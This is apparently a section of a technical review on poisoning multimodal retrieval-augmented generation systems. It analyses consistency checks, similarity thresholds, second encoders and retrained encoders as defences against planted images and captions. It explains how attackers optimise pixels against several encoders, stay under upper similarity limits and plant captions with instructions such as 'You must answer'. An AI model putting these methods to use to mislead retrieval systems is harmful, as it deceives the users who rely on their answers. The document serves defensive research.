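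| The Bull & Stirrup, with its red downspouts | Written by someone who knew the real pub | Conflict |

Only the last caption exposes the edit, because it is independent of the altered photograph and mentions the relevant detail. A generated caption can also be independent if the operator made it from the genuine image before someone replaced that image, but it would still have to mention the downspouts. Asking the captioning model for more detail would help in that case. If the image was already altered when it arrived, a more detailed caption would only be more likely to repeat the false detail, although that might give a fact-checker a specific claim to check. The captions in *Vis-Poison* were concise summaries for retrieval, so they probably omitted more than longer captions would have.

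Independent captions are therefore no guarantee. Let $m$ be the share of them that mention the altered detail, $d$ the detection rate when they do, and $f$ the false positive rate, which also applies when the caption gives the check nothing to find. The overall detection rate is then

$$md+(1-m)f$$

With invented values of $m=10\%$, $d=90\%$ and $f=5\%$, the check catches 13.5% of the altered images. Improving the checking model raises $d$ but does not change $m$, which depends on how people write captions and what users ask. *Vis-Poison* did not compare its altered images with independent human captions, so $m$ is unknown, although other poisoning studies have used WebQA images with their stored captions.

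### Asking about the altered detail

The study didn't test a check based on detailed questions about the image either. Questions drawn from the caption would miss the downspouts if the caption doesn't mention them. If a question did cover their colour, the correct answer for the altered photograph would be "black", which is the attacker's answer, and the entry would contain nothing to compare it with.

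The checking model might also fail to see the alteration. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on images edited to contradict what is usually true, such as an animal with a missing part or a product with a changed logo. GPT-5 answered 78.3% of the questions correctly on the original images but only 46.7% on the edited ones. For 51.3% of the edited images, it gave the answer that is usually true. The test was deliberately difficult, because the prompts reminded the models of what is normal before asking the question. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports even lower accuracy on animals with an extra leg. Models counted the legs correctly in 2.12% of cases on average, and in 1.01% for birds. A model that sees a rooster with five toes on one foot may likewise give the usual number, four.

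A generator that misses an altered detail, such as an extra toe, still gives the right answer, but a checking model that misses it lets the poisoned entry through. If the same model does both jobs, many of the edits that the check misses will also fail to mislead the generator. The edits that do mislead it are mostly ones the model can detect, so the main obstacle to catching them is the lack of an independent record to check them against. A weaker checking model could also miss edits that the generator detects.

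A closer view helps some models. In tests by Sun and colleagues, enlarging the altered region raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 points, and cropping the image to that region raised GPT-5's by 4.5 points. None of the six open models gained more than half a point from either view. Putting the original image beside the edited one improved GPT-5's accuracy by 7.8 points, which still left many errors. These two commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at noticing such details. But the region to enlarge was known in advance in these tests. A check without the user's query would have to inspect every detail someone might ask about.

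### Pages that have no caption

Some corpora have no captions. Visual document retrieval systems, for example, store each page as an image, and the generator reads the retrieved page directly. An operator can extract the page's printed text and use it as a caption, but that text comes from the same image, so comparing the two is again circular.

In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) attacked these systems by planting a single page in collections of 1,000 and 1,538 pages. In their main attack, the attacker has full access to the retriever and the generator. The attacker slightly changes the pixels of a page unrelated to any test question until the page's embedding matches the target query and the page makes the generator give the chosen answer. To a person, the altered page looks almost the same as the original.

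The attack was tested on one query with five different starting pages, in the collection of 1,000. The planted page ranked first in every run with CLIP as the retriever, in 60% to 80% of runs with GME, and in 40% to 60% with ColPali. GME and ColPali are newer and handle document pages better. CLIP was an easy target, since even without an attack it put a relevant page first for only 21% of the test queries, compared with 67% for ColPali.

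The target system never retrieved a page whose pixels the attacker had optimised on a different retriever and generator. Attackers without access to the target's models had more success by using a generative model to draw a new page. Pages from Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first in 60% to 100% of runs but seem to have had little influence on the answers. Shereen and colleagues scored how closely each answer resembled the one the attacker wanted, and the scores for these pages averaged between 0.40 and 0.55, about the same as for failed attacks (0.46). GPT-5's pages ranked first in only 20% to 40% of runs, but their scores were roughly 0.6 to 0.9 when the generator received them.

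A model that reads a page with altered pixels can detect that it doesn't answer the query, because the visible text is still about an unrelated subject. The same check could miss a generated page, which can present the false answer in a relevant, internally consistent document.

Shereen and colleagues tested defences only against pages with altered pixels. In one defence, a vision-language model judged whether the retrieved page was relevant to the query. Two of the three judges, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, almost never accepted the planted page, while SmolVLM accepted it 63% of the time. When the attacker also optimised the page against a particular judge, that judge accepted it 87% to 100% of the time. They conclude that judges do not make the system more robust. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because pages optimised against other judges still failed against Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3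 about 99% of the time. A judge that the attacker can't access may therefore stop pages of this type, but a relevance check has no obvious way to catch a generated page that is on topic and wrong.

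## Honest captions that do not match their images

If every attacker carelessly planted obvious mismatches, such as captions about sheep on photographs of aeroplanes, a consistency check would catch most of them, but it would also flag honest entries whose captions fit their images badly. Honest entries normally far outnumber poisoned ones, so even a fairly accurate check can produce thousands of false alarms for each poisoned entry it finds.

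### Why honest captions score badly

The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists common faults in raw image-text data from the web: images that don't match their text, boilerplate alt text, spam and duplicates. Correct captions can also score badly. The examples below are invented, except for the toilet seat that Ovcharenko and Schelter found on Amazon.

| Cause | Image | Stored caption | Value to a retrieval system |
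|---|---|---|---|
| Text written for search engines | A running shoe | Cheap trainers, best price, free delivery | Low |
| Names and events | A woman in a black dress | Jennie at the 2023 Met Gala | High |
| Product codes | A grey power adapter | PX-4471-B | High for anyone searching for that code |
| Specialist images | A chest X-ray | Small left apical pneumothorax | High |
| Languages the encoder handles badly | A wooden house by the Bosphorus | Boğaz kıyısında ahşap bir yalı | High |
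| Plain errors | A pink toilet seat | Colour: white | Harmful |

Search engines rely on alt text to interpret pictures, so many site owners write it to improve their ranking rather than to describe the image. *Who's in and who's out?* cites a survey of the home pages of the million most popular websites. The survey found no alt text for 22.1% of the images, and uninformative text such as "blank" for 10.9% of the images that had any. A corpus would lose little if a check removed entries like these.

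A product code is different, because a user may search for exactly that code. An encoder can hardly link the code to the adapter's appearance unless the code is printed on the adapter. If it is, the score can be very high, because CLIP reads text in images well. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), a study of training data selection, therefore mirrors each image before scoring it, which makes the text harder to read but leaves the objects recognisable. *Devil in the Number* (2023) instead masks part of the caption and scores the rest. An operator could mask product codes in the same way, which would spare honest catalogue entries but let an attacker change a code without affecting the score.

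Specialist images are difficult because general encoders were trained on few of them. *iEBAKER* (2025), a system for searching aerial and satellite images, drops pairs with low similarity during training. Dropping such pairs from a retrieval corpus would be riskier.

When a mismatch is a plain error, the check correctly detects that the caption and image conflict. These entries still count as false positives here because nobody planted them, although an operator may be glad to find them. In such cases the check works as quality control, and its flags provide little evidence of attacks.

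### Useful captions and high scores

A caption is most useful to retrieval when it includes information that the image cannot show. The caption "a dining room" adds little to a photograph of one, because a generator can recognize the room from the image. A caption that includes whose dining room it is and why someone photographed it may answer a question that the image can't. But an encoder often can't match such details to the image, so captions that include them tend to score lower.

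Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore on news photographs from a New York Times dataset, in which 95% of captions name at least one person, place or other entity. For 106 images, annotators had compared two machine-written captions and chosen the one closer to the published caption. CLIPScore rated the chosen caption higher 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. METEOR, which compares words with the published caption, did so 93% of the time. For a photograph of a room, CLIPScore gave the higher score to "The dining room at Elle Decor", while the annotators chose a caption that mentioned the Junior League of New York. According to the published caption, the house was on a tour by that organisation.

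METEOR had an advantage because it used the same published caption as the annotators. The 65% shows that the score often fails to rank the more informative news caption higher, but it is not a false positive rate, since the test compared two captions of the same image.

*Focus! Relevant and Sufficient Context Selection for News Image Captioning* (2022) found a similar problem when selecting sentences from an article to help a model write a caption. Using the ten sentences that a fine-tuned CLIP rated most similar to the photograph led to worse captions than another selection method, because CLIP's choices missed names that had no visible counterpart and left out the story's main point. In a test on news videos, *A Benchmarking Methodology to Assess Open-Source Video Large Language Models* (2026) concluded that CLIPScore reflected the general visual context and not the caption's accuracy.

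A simple model shows how much such details could lower the score. Suppose a caption's embedding combines a direction $v$ for what the image shows with a direction $n$ for what it can't show:

$$t=\alpha v+\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,n$$

If $v$ and $n$ have length 1 and are at right angles, and the image embedding $x$ has no component along $n$, then

$$\cos(x,t)=\alpha\cos(x,v)$$

A similarity of 0.33 for a purely visual caption falls to 0.23 when $\alpha=0.7$. A caption about the wrong subject might lower the similarity by about as much. These numbers are only illustrative, because real embeddings don't divide so neatly and the model leaves out the modality gap.

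Names in a caption don't always lower its score. Hessel and colleagues found that CLIP confidently matched Muhammad Ali's name to a picture of him boxing, and that it rated 1933 a more likely date than 1977 for a black-and-white photograph. Low scores for honest captions should be a bigger problem with people and places that rarely appear on the web. A generator is also less likely to have learned about these in training, so their entries may be the most useful ones to retrieve.

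### How many honest pairs are mismatched

No published study appears to have measured the false positive rate of a consistency check on a live retrieval corpus. Ha and colleagues chose their 5% rate in advance, and Edemacu and Shokri show similarity curves without giving a rate. The closest evidence comes from research on noisy correspondence, the problem of training models on image-text pairs when some are mismatched.

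According to *BiCro* (2023), about 3% to 20% of the pairs in Conceptual Captions are mismatched or only weakly matched. *Noisy Correspondence Learning with Self-Reinforcing Errors Mitigation* (2023) puts the share at about 20% for CC152K, a subset of Conceptual Captions. Both figures are for data that had already been cleaned automatically, not for raw web pages.

Most of the controlled experiments provide little evidence about honest captions, because researchers create the mismatches themselves. *Noisy Correspondence Learning with Self-Reinforcing Errors Mitigation* shuffles images and captions at random until 20%, 40% or 60% of the pairs are wrong, and *ReCon* (2025) tests simulated noise at the same three levels. Random shuffling mostly produces unrelated pairs, such as a sheep and an aeroplane, and doesn't produce correct captions that include details missing from the picture. *PC²*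 (2024) introduced a more realistic benchmark, Noise of Web, but it too is for training retrieval models, not for detecting poison.

Mismatched honest pairs also limit what a better model can achieve. Let $w$ be the share of honest entries with a real mismatch, $d_w$ the share of those that the check flags, and $e$ the share of well-matched honest entries that it flags by mistake. The false positive rate is

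$$f=w\,d_w+(1-w)\,e$$

A check that recognised every mismatch and made no mistakes would have $d_w=1$ and $e=0$, so its false positive rate would be $w$. If honest entries in a corpus the size of InfoSeek were mismatched as often as those in Conceptual Captions, this check would flag between 14,000 and 96,000 of them. The true figure for InfoSeek is unknown. A check that flags only contradictions would flag fewer honest entries, because many weakly matched captions do not contradict the image.

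### Which entries a similarity filter removes

*Who's in and who's out?* audited the CLIP filter used in DataComp. It applied the filter to 12.8 million image-caption pairs from the web, kept the 30% with the highest similarity, and compared pass rates (the share of pairs kept) across different kinds of pairs.

Language made a large difference to pass rates. In a sample of 100,000 pairs, 35.5% had English text, and 48% of these passed. If the sample is representative, about 20% of the other pairs passed, and the share with English text rose from about a third of all pairs to 57% of those that passed. Pairs from web addresses and servers associated with Western countries also passed more often than others. This difference shrank when the audit considered only English text, but it didn't always disappear.

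Captions containing words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the filter much less often than captions with other identity terms. Among images in which software detected a single face, it labelled 42.1% more faces as male than as female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. These labels are unreliable, and the differences don't prove that the encoder treats otherwise identical pairs differently, because some groups may appear more often on websites with careful alt text.

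The audit also found that product and news captions don't always score badly, which is evidence against a simple version of the argument about useful captions. Shops and stock photo sites dominated the list of websites with the highest pass rates, and a selection of popular news sites passed more often than average, especially those from the United States and Britain. But the pass rate was below average in a broader category of news and media sites.

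These pass rates don't directly give the false positive rates of a sensible check. The filter removes 70% of all pairs by design, and nearly all of those are presumably honest in the sense that nobody planted them, so an operator would choose a much lower threshold. If similarities in English and in other languages follow bell curves with the same spread, the pass rates of 48% and 20% put the averages about 0.8 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 5% of English entries would then flag about 20% of entries in other languages. This estimate is for the version of CLIP in the audit, and newer encoders trained on many languages should have a smaller gap.

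Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues give stronger evidence in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) that the language itself lowers the score. They translated the captions of 128 million web pairs into English and filtered the data again. Before translation, English captions dominated the best-scoring pairs, although they made up about a third of the data. After translation, most of the best-scoring pairs had captions originally in other languages, and only about two-thirds of the selected images were the same as before. Translation changed only the captions, so many of the pairs excluded the first time had scored badly because of their language.

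The filtered English data tends to lack things such as the kiji, Japan's national bird, and the yalı, a traditional Turkish waterside house. If a check removed entries about them from a retrieval corpus, a question about a yalı might have no source left. An operator could reduce this problem by translating each caption only to compute its score and keeping the original in the corpus.

### What a flag is worth

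Even without these differences between groups, the base rate makes most flags wrong. Suppose a corpus has $N$ honest entries and $P$ poisoned ones, and a check has detection rate $d$ and false positive rate $f$. The share of flags that are correct, called the precision, is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{Pd}{Pd+Nf}$$

Liu and colleagues planted five poisoned entries per targeted question among the 481,782 entries in InfoSeek. A check with a 5% false positive rate would flag about 24,100 honest entries. Even if it caught all five poisoned ones, only about 1 in 4,800 flagged entries would be poisoned. CASCADE's average false positive rate at full detection is higher, at 5.79%, so it would flag more honest entries.

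The flag does carry information. Dividing the correct flags by the false ones gives

$$\frac{Pd}{Nf}=\frac{P}{N}\times\frac{d}{f}$$

If a check flags every poisoned entry and 5% of honest ones, a flag multiplies the odds that an entry is poisoned by 20. Those odds start at about 1 to 96,000, so they are still only about 1 to 4,800 after the flag.

The table shows precision with perfect detection, for an attacker who targets one question and for one who targets 50 with five entries each.

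| False positive rate | Honest entries flagged | Precision, 5 poisoned entries | Precision, 250 poisoned entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24,089 | 0.02% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 4,818 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 482 | 1.0% | 34% |
| 0.001% | 5 | 51% | 98% |

With five poisoned entries, the check can wrongly flag only about one honest entry in 96,000 if half its flags are to be correct. None of the published checks discussed so far comes close to that rate. A stricter threshold would also miss some poisoned entries, so precision in practice would be lower than in the table.

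A check with low precision can still be useful if each flag causes almost no work or harm, because an operator can then tolerate thousands of them. Defenders of consistency checks therefore suggest ways to raise fewer false flags or to reduce the work or harm each one causes.

### Checking only the retrieved entries

An operator who checks only the five entries retrieved for a query no longer has to deal with 24,000 flags at once. But users will notice the false alarms sooner. If each honest entry has a 5% chance of a flag and the flags are independent, the chance that an honest result set loses at least one entry is

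$$1-(1-0.05)^5\approx 22.6\%$$

Many of these losses are harmless, because the system can fetch the sixth entry instead, and the discarded entry may not have contained the answer. If only one entry contains the answer, the system loses it for 5% of questions. This may happen more often for questions about names and dates, because the captions that answer them tend to score lower.

Flags are also unlikely to be independent. Five entries about the same Turkish house may all have Turkish captions, and if they all scored badly for the same reason, the whole set could disappear at once. If flags were independent, a set of five would still lose at least one entry 67% of the time at the 20% rate estimated above for captions in other languages.

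Checking only retrieved entries improves precision, because poisoned entries are more common among the results for a targeted question than in the whole corpus. Suppose each query retrieves five entries, and one query in 1,000 is targeted and retrieves one poisoned entry among its five. With perfect detection and a 5% false positive rate, about 1 flag in 250 is correct, compared with 1 in 4,800 for the whole corpus. An operator who deletes every flagged entry would still remove about 250 honest results for each poisoned one.

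The 5% rate might not hold for retrieved entries, since a hybrid retriever tends to favour well-matched pairs, so the operator should set the threshold using the results of real queries.

### A separate threshold for each source

If news captions normally score lower than catalogue captions, the obvious remedy is to compare each caption's score with those of its own kind. Suppose a corpus contains equal numbers of catalogue and news entries, with invented average similarities of 0.30 and 0.22. Careless attackers plant entries that average 0.15, as in the experiment with sheep captions. The standard deviation is 0.07 in all three groups.

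| Threshold | Honest catalogue entries flagged | Honest news entries flagged | Poisoned catalogue entries caught | Poisoned news entries caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1275 for all | 0.7% | 9.3% | 37% | 37% |
| 0.185 for the catalogue, 0.105 for news | 5% | 5% | 69% | 26% |

Both settings flag 5% of honest entries overall. Separate thresholds spread the false alarms evenly. If the poison is also spread evenly, they raise the detection rate from 37% to about 48%. But they protect the news section less than a single threshold does, so an attacker has a reason to plant the poisoned entry there. An operator who sets a separate threshold for each language faces the same problem.

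The operator can choose these thresholds without assuming normal distributions by using the standard conformal rule that Chen and colleagues describe. The operator collects $l$ honest entries from a source as the reference set and scores each one, for example by 1 minus its image-caption similarity. A new entry gets its p-value from the same ranking as in CASCADE, but here the check flags the entry if $p\le\epsilon$. This keeps the false positive rate for that source at or below $\epsilon$, provided new honest entries are exchangeable with the reference entries.

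The smallest possible p-value is $1/(l+1)$, so the rule needs at least 19 reference entries before it can flag anything at the 5% level, and at least 999 at the 0.1% level. A small website or a new contributor may have too few. The limit applies only to the source as a whole, so entries in one language could still be flagged much more often than the rest. A site that starts covering a new subject may also break the exchangeability condition without any attack.

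An operator could instead change the encoder. *Rule-driven News Captioning* (2024) fine-tuned CLIP on two collections of news captions before using it to match names to photographs, because news differs so much from CLIP's original training data. If fine-tuning raised the scores of honest news captions, an operator could use a higher threshold for them. But false captions written in the same style might gain just as much, so the operator would need to measure the change in scores for both.

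### Lowering the rank or asking for review

A check can also lower an entry's rank instead of deleting it. Whether this helps depends on how many entries the generator receives. If it receives only the first result, moving the correct entry to second place has the same effect as deleting it for that query. If it receives all five retrieved entries, reordering them still leaves the poisoned entry in its input.

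Ranking badly matched entries lower can also help an attacker whose image and caption agree. None of the planted pairs in the audit by Ha and colleagues scored below their 5% threshold, so a penalty applied there would not have lowered any of them, and any honest entry it pushed down would have made room for them. Against careless attackers, a penalty is less effective than deletion, because the mismatched entry stays in the corpus and can still be retrieved when few other entries compete with it.

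Human review preserves more honest entries, but poisoned entries are so rare that finding them this way takes a lot of time. At one minute per entry, one person would need about 400 hours, or ten working weeks, to review the 24,100 flags from a full scan of InfoSeek. Reviewers would see thousands of honest entries between poisoned ones and might start approving flagged entries out of habit. They may also be unable to verify a name or date from the picture alone.

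Review becomes more practical after the first scan, when only new or edited entries need checking. If a site receives 1,000 of these a day, a 5% false positive rate produces about 50 flags, or less than an hour's work. The operator can keep flagged entries out of search results until someone has examined them. This approach is probably the best reply to the objection that review takes too much work, if the operator can trust the older entries and contributors can accept a delay. It wouldn't suit a corpus that grows by a million entries a day.

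### Replacing captions with generated ones

An operator could have a model write a new caption for every image instead of looking for bad captions. This would remove most of the mismatch, along with any false caption that an attacker has attached to a real photograph. It would not help against the generated photograph of a white dress, because an accurate new caption would say that the dress is white.

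This change removes any information that was only in the original caption. The photograph of Jennie, for example, might now have the caption "a woman in a long black dress". The entry still shows the colour, but its text no longer identifies Jennie or the 2023 Met Gala. A retriever might find the photograph by recognising her face, but this would be less likely to work for someone less famous. A product code would be lost unless it was visible in the image.

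The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues gives indirect evidence about replacing captions. They trained CLIP models from scratch on different versions of the data and tested them on ImageNet and on a set of 38 tasks that includes ImageNet.

| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered pairs with original captions | 31.6% | 35.0% |
| The same images, with translated captions | 30.4% | 33.1% |
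| Pairs filtered after translation | 32.9% | 35.9% |
| Both filtered sets, with original and translated captions | 33.6% | 36.1% |

Replacing the captions of images that had already passed the filter with translations made the model worse, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to translation errors. Web captions are often short fragments or mix several languages, and the translation model handled these badly. Translation helped when it also changed which images passed the filter, and adding the original captions improved the results further.

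These were training experiments, and a translation is at least meant to keep the names and dates that a caption generated from the image can't recover. Generated captions could therefore lose more information in retrieval. An operator can avoid this loss by storing both captions, with the generated one helping users find what the picture shows and the original supplying the rest. But the model that generates answers then still reads the original, including any false name or date an attacker has put in it.

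## Whether the query, a second encoder or other entries add information

An attacker who supplies both the image and the caption can make them agree, and so pass a check that looks only at those two. But users write the queries, the operator chooses the encoders, and other people contributed most of the corpus. Consistency checks can work against careful attackers only if at least one of these provides information the attacker couldn't fake.

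### Entries that match the query too well

An attacker can tune a planted image's pixels so that it matches the query more closely than a genuine image of the right subject does. Ha and colleagues found that, when the attacker had access to the retriever, planted images were 31.2% more similar to the query than the true images on MultimodalQA and 40.7% more similar on WebQA.

This suggests a two-sided threshold. The usual lower limit removes entries that match badly, and a second limit $u$ removes entries that match suspiciously well. The weakness of the upper limit follows from the retrieval condition. Let $m$ be the similarity between the query and the best honest entry. A planted entry with similarity $s$ ranks first and passes the check whenever

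$$m<s\le u$$

This range is empty only if $m\ge u$, meaning the best honest entry is itself at or above the limit. So for every query where the check accepts the right answer with some margin, a poisoned entry can score higher and still pass. An attacker who knows roughly where the limit lies can stop the optimisation early, and the poisoned entry will still rank first, though by a small margin.

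The limit is also hard to set. In *Re-ranking the Context for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Mortaheb, Khojastepour and colleagues compared photographs with 2,000 relevant and 2,000 irrelevant statements. CLIP's cosine similarities ranged from about 0.13 to 0.35, the averages for relevant and irrelevant statements differed by only 0.03, and the best single cut-off classified about 65% of the statements correctly. If Ha and colleagues' percentages are relative increases, a planted image would score 0.33 or 0.35 where the true one scores 0.25. That is high compared with the true image's score, but within the normal range for other queries.

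Some attacks don't make the planted entries unusually similar to the query. *DSPrompt* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of PoisonedEye that moves an image towards the centre of a whole class, so that many queries about the class retrieve it. The planted entries had an average similarity of 0.68 to the query, and the honest ones 0.67. Because the averages differ by only 0.01, an upper limit on similarity could do almost nothing against this attack. It also had only a modest effect on M3Att.

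The best result for an upper limit on similarity comes from text retrieval. In *BiRD*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a limit of 0.85, with no other defence, against the PoisonedRAG attack, which plants false passages. The attack succeeded on 34% to 53% of questions, depending on the dataset, compared with 85% to 93% for what appears to be the same system with no defence. The limit is therefore useful against attackers who push similarity as high as they can, but the test did not include attackers trying to stay under it. *InceptionRAG* (2026), another attack on text retrieval, uses harmful passages that are only weakly related to the query. The paper argues that this design would probably make the passages look like ordinary noise, but does not measure this.

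### Changing the query, or counting across queries

Rewording the query before searching barely helps, even though an attacker who tuned an entry to one wording can't know the new one. The embedding depends mostly on the query's meaning, which a paraphrase keeps. When Ha and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the questions, the share for which the optimised entry ranked first fell only from 88.8% to 85.6%. Edemacu and Shokri saw no drop for CLIP on MultimodalQA, where the planted caption ranked first for 40.4% of the original questions and 40.9% of the reworded ones.

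Counting how often each entry is retrieved is more promising against images meant to spoil every answer. Such an image has to appear in the results for unrelated questions. With five of them in the corpus, Ha and colleagues' system found the right entry for 1.6% of MultimodalQA questions and for none on WebQA. An operator who logs results would see the same few entries keep recurring, and the attacker can't prevent this without giving up the aim of spoiling every answer.

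Counting how often each entry is retrieved would also make M3Att's images stand out, though less clearly. Forty of them made up less than 1% of each corpus, so each corpus held more than 4,000 entries, and an average entry would appear in at most 0.125% of top-five lists. One planted image appeared in 5% of them. But unpoisoned entries can also lie unusually close to many queries, so a count would produce false alarms. It also can't detect an entry that targets a single question, like the white dress.

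### Asking a second encoder

Pixel changes exploit the quirks of a particular network, so a second encoder may rank the same image lower. However, Ha and colleagues optimised images against CLIP and conclude that the attack on single questions transfers well to OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP with different training data, and to SigLIP.

Ha and colleagues also report results for the generated images before optimisation, which allows a more careful reading of the figures. They ran the comparison twice, once with false captions from GPT-4 and once with false captions from Mistral-7B, a much weaker language model. The table gives the share of MultimodalQA questions for which the planted entry ranked first.

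| Caption writer | Planted image | CLIP | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Generated only | 36.0% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4 | Optimised against CLIP | 88.8% | 52.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Generated only | 25.6% | 24.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Optimised against CLIP | 100.0% | 69.6% |

With GPT-4's captions, optimising the pixels gained 52.8 points on CLIP but only 8 on OpenCLIP, so most of the attack's success on OpenCLIP came from the plain relevance of a picture of a white dress to a question about a dress. With Mistral's captions, the gain was 74.4 points on CLIP and 44.8 on OpenCLIP, so an operator can't count on the pixel changes failing on another encoder.

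If the operator passed an entry to the generator only when both encoders ranked it first, the optimised entries with GPT-4's captions would get through for between 41.6% and 52.8% of questions. The lower figure is the smallest possible overlap between the two encoders' shares. Before the attack, CLIP put the right entry first for 83.2% of questions and OpenCLIP for about 85%, so the rule would keep the right entry for between 68% and 83%. The rule would meaningfully reduce poisoning, but how many right entries it lost would depend on how often the encoders make different mistakes.

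The all-query image should be much easier to catch. It starts as random noise, and its caption contains only a claim that the entry is relevant to every query. Ha and colleagues found that its embedding shifts substantially in another encoder, though they show this in a plot and give no retrieval rate. Nothing should make OpenCLIP place noise near a question about a dress, so the two encoders' similarity scores should differ sharply. An ensemble would therefore work best against this attack, which counting already exposes.

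False captions aren't tailored to a particular encoder, so a second encoder is likely to retrieve them too. On WebQA, CLIP and FLAVA each retrieved Edemacu and Shokri's planted captions for 89.1% of queries, and OpenCLIP did so for 94.1%. SigLIP retrieved them for only 11.4%, but it found a correct image for just 15.7% of queries without an attack, so its disagreement with the others would indicate poor retrieval rather than poison. Edemacu and Shokri suggest filtering by disagreement among retrievers as future work, but given their results, this looks unlikely to stop their attack.

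A version of the same idea that takes less computation shows one model the image twice, the second time with coarser colours or some blur, on the theory that this removes fragile pixel changes. Ha and colleagues combined this with a test for unnatural text and set the false positive rate at 5%. The detector caught 7.2% of the entries optimised for single questions and 3.2% to 4.0% of those optimised for all queries, close to the 5% that random flagging would catch. It caught slightly more, 10.4%, of the generated images that had no pixel changes, so those detections must have had another cause.

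Attackers can also optimise against several encoders at once by adding up the similarities:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{j}\cos\big(f^{(j)}_{\text{img}}(I+\delta),\,f^{(j)}_{\text{text}}(q)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Only a few encoders are in wide use, so an attacker could design poison to fool all the likely ones. A second encoder therefore helps most if the operator keeps it private. *RAGuard* (2026) reports a similar case in text retrieval. Passages written to mislead embeddings never succeeded against BM25, a formula that ranks passages by the keywords they share with the query, until poison made up 30% of the material. At that level, they succeeded 1.1% of the time. The paper adds that a real attacker would write passages to defeat both kinds of search.

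### Retraining the encoder

DSPrompt modifies the retriever rather than adding a second one. It keeps the encoder's weights fixed and inserts a few trainable vectors into every layer. A simulated attacker repeatedly generates poisoned entries against the current version, and training adjusts the vectors to rank those entries lower. The training objective also penalises changes to the embeddings of unpoisoned content, so that ordinary searches still work. The added vectors amount to less than 1% of the encoder's parameters.

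Liu, Lai and colleagues compared it with RoCLIP, which matches each image with the caption most consistent with it. They used RoCLIP to rerank the results, and it is the closest method they tested to a consistency check. The middle columns show how often a poisoned entry ranked first. The last column is the share of queries for which the system with DSPrompt gave the same answer as it would with a clean corpus.

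| Attack and dataset | No defence | RoCLIP | DSPrompt | Answers preserved by DSPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEye, Places365 | 82.30% | 25.75% | 6.71% | 93.18% |
| PoisonedEye, ImageNet | 71.40% | 57.56% | 4.40% | 95.40% |
| All-query image, WebQA | 73.00% | 67.00% | 0.28% | 80.21% |
| Clean-label pairs, InfoSeek | 100.00% | 83.00% | 18.00% | 70.00% |

The clean-label pairs, whose image and text match by design, are the hardest case for both defences. With RoCLIP, one of them still ranked in the top three for every query, and the attack succeeded on 58% of queries, against 60% with no defence. DSPrompt cut the success rate to 12%. Another 18% of answers with DSPrompt were neither the attacker's nor the original, probably because the new embeddings also changed which unpoisoned entries ranked first.

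These are the best published results here against entries with attacker-optimised pixels, and the training simulated only PoisonedEye. There are two reasons for caution. The simulated attacker's texts contain instructions such as "You must answer", and so do the planted captions for the all-query image. Because each entry's embedding combines its image and its text, DSPrompt may partly have learned to demote text containing instructions. That would fit its weaker result on clean-label pairs, whose text contains false claims instead. Liu, Lai and colleagues also appear to test poisons optimised against the original encoder, since they show the same poisons scoring high before retraining and low afterwards. An attacker with a copy of the retrained encoder could optimise against it instead.

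DSPrompt also has no obvious way to demote a generated image of a white dress whose pixels are unmodified. It is trained to ignore similarity that comes from small pixel changes, but this image is similar to the query because it shows what the query describes.

### Asking the image and the caption separately

The operator can also use the query to focus a check on the detail the user asks about. The operator puts the user's question to a vision-language model twice, once with only the image and once with only the caption, and compares the answers. The prompt must allow "can't tell" as an answer. A question about the colour of Jennie's dress would have to become "What colour is the dress?" for the image, because the photograph may not identify Jennie.

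The table works this through for the dress. It is reasoning, not a measured result, and it assumes a model that makes no mistakes.

| Entry | Image alone | Caption alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, caption says black | Black | Black | Agreement |
| Real photograph, caption gives no colour | Black | Can't tell | Nothing to compare |
| Real photograph, false caption says white | Black | White | Conflict |
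| Generated photograph of a white dress, caption says white | White | White | Agreement |
| Photograph recoloured white, caption gives no colour | White | Can't tell | Nothing to compare |
| Photograph recoloured white, older caption says black | White | Black | Conflict |

The check detects a false caption on a real photograph if the false claim is about something visible. It passes the pair in which a false image and a false caption match. The recoloured photograph with a sparse caption gives the same result as an honest entry with a sparse caption, so the operator can't flag it without also flagging honest entries, and sparse captions are common.

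Checking entries against the user's question produces fewer false alarms and takes fewer model calls than content checks that run without a query. If the model gets 2% of its answers wrong, the false positive rate falls from about 11.4% with six questions per entry to at most about 4% when the user's question is asked once of the image and once of the caption. The rate would be even lower in practice because many captions give no answer to compare. Five retrieved entries need ten model calls instead of 55. The user's question also determines which contradictions matter, since a caption with the wrong year does no harm to someone asking about the colour.

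The value of the comparison depends on the generator. Ha and colleagues' generator mostly followed the image when the caption contradicted it, so a conflict would often have done no damage. A generator that relies more on text would benefit from the comparison. A conflict also doesn't show whether the image or the caption is false, so the operator still has to drop the entry or choose which of the two to trust.

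Questions that need several sources are a problem because each source alone may give a different answer or none. *RAGuard* includes a signal based on how answers change when part of the context is removed, but warns that answers to multi-step questions also change this way without poisoning. This would affect WebQA, whose questions often need two entries.

The closest published system, *Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026), produces three candidate answers: one from the model's own knowledge, one from retrieved text only, and one from text and images together. It chooses among them by how reliable the sources are, and its best balanced score was 0.816. That score doesn't test the comparison above, because the system selects an answer instead of flagging entries whose image and caption conflict, and none of its candidates uses only the image.

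### Comparing an entry with the others retrieved

Other people's photographs of the same gala are evidence the attacker didn't create. If four of the five retrieved entries show or describe a black dress and the fifth shows or describes a white one, the fifth is suspect, even if its own image and caption agree. In principle, checking against other entries could expose even the generated image of the white dress, which a second encoder or a comparison of separate answers would miss.

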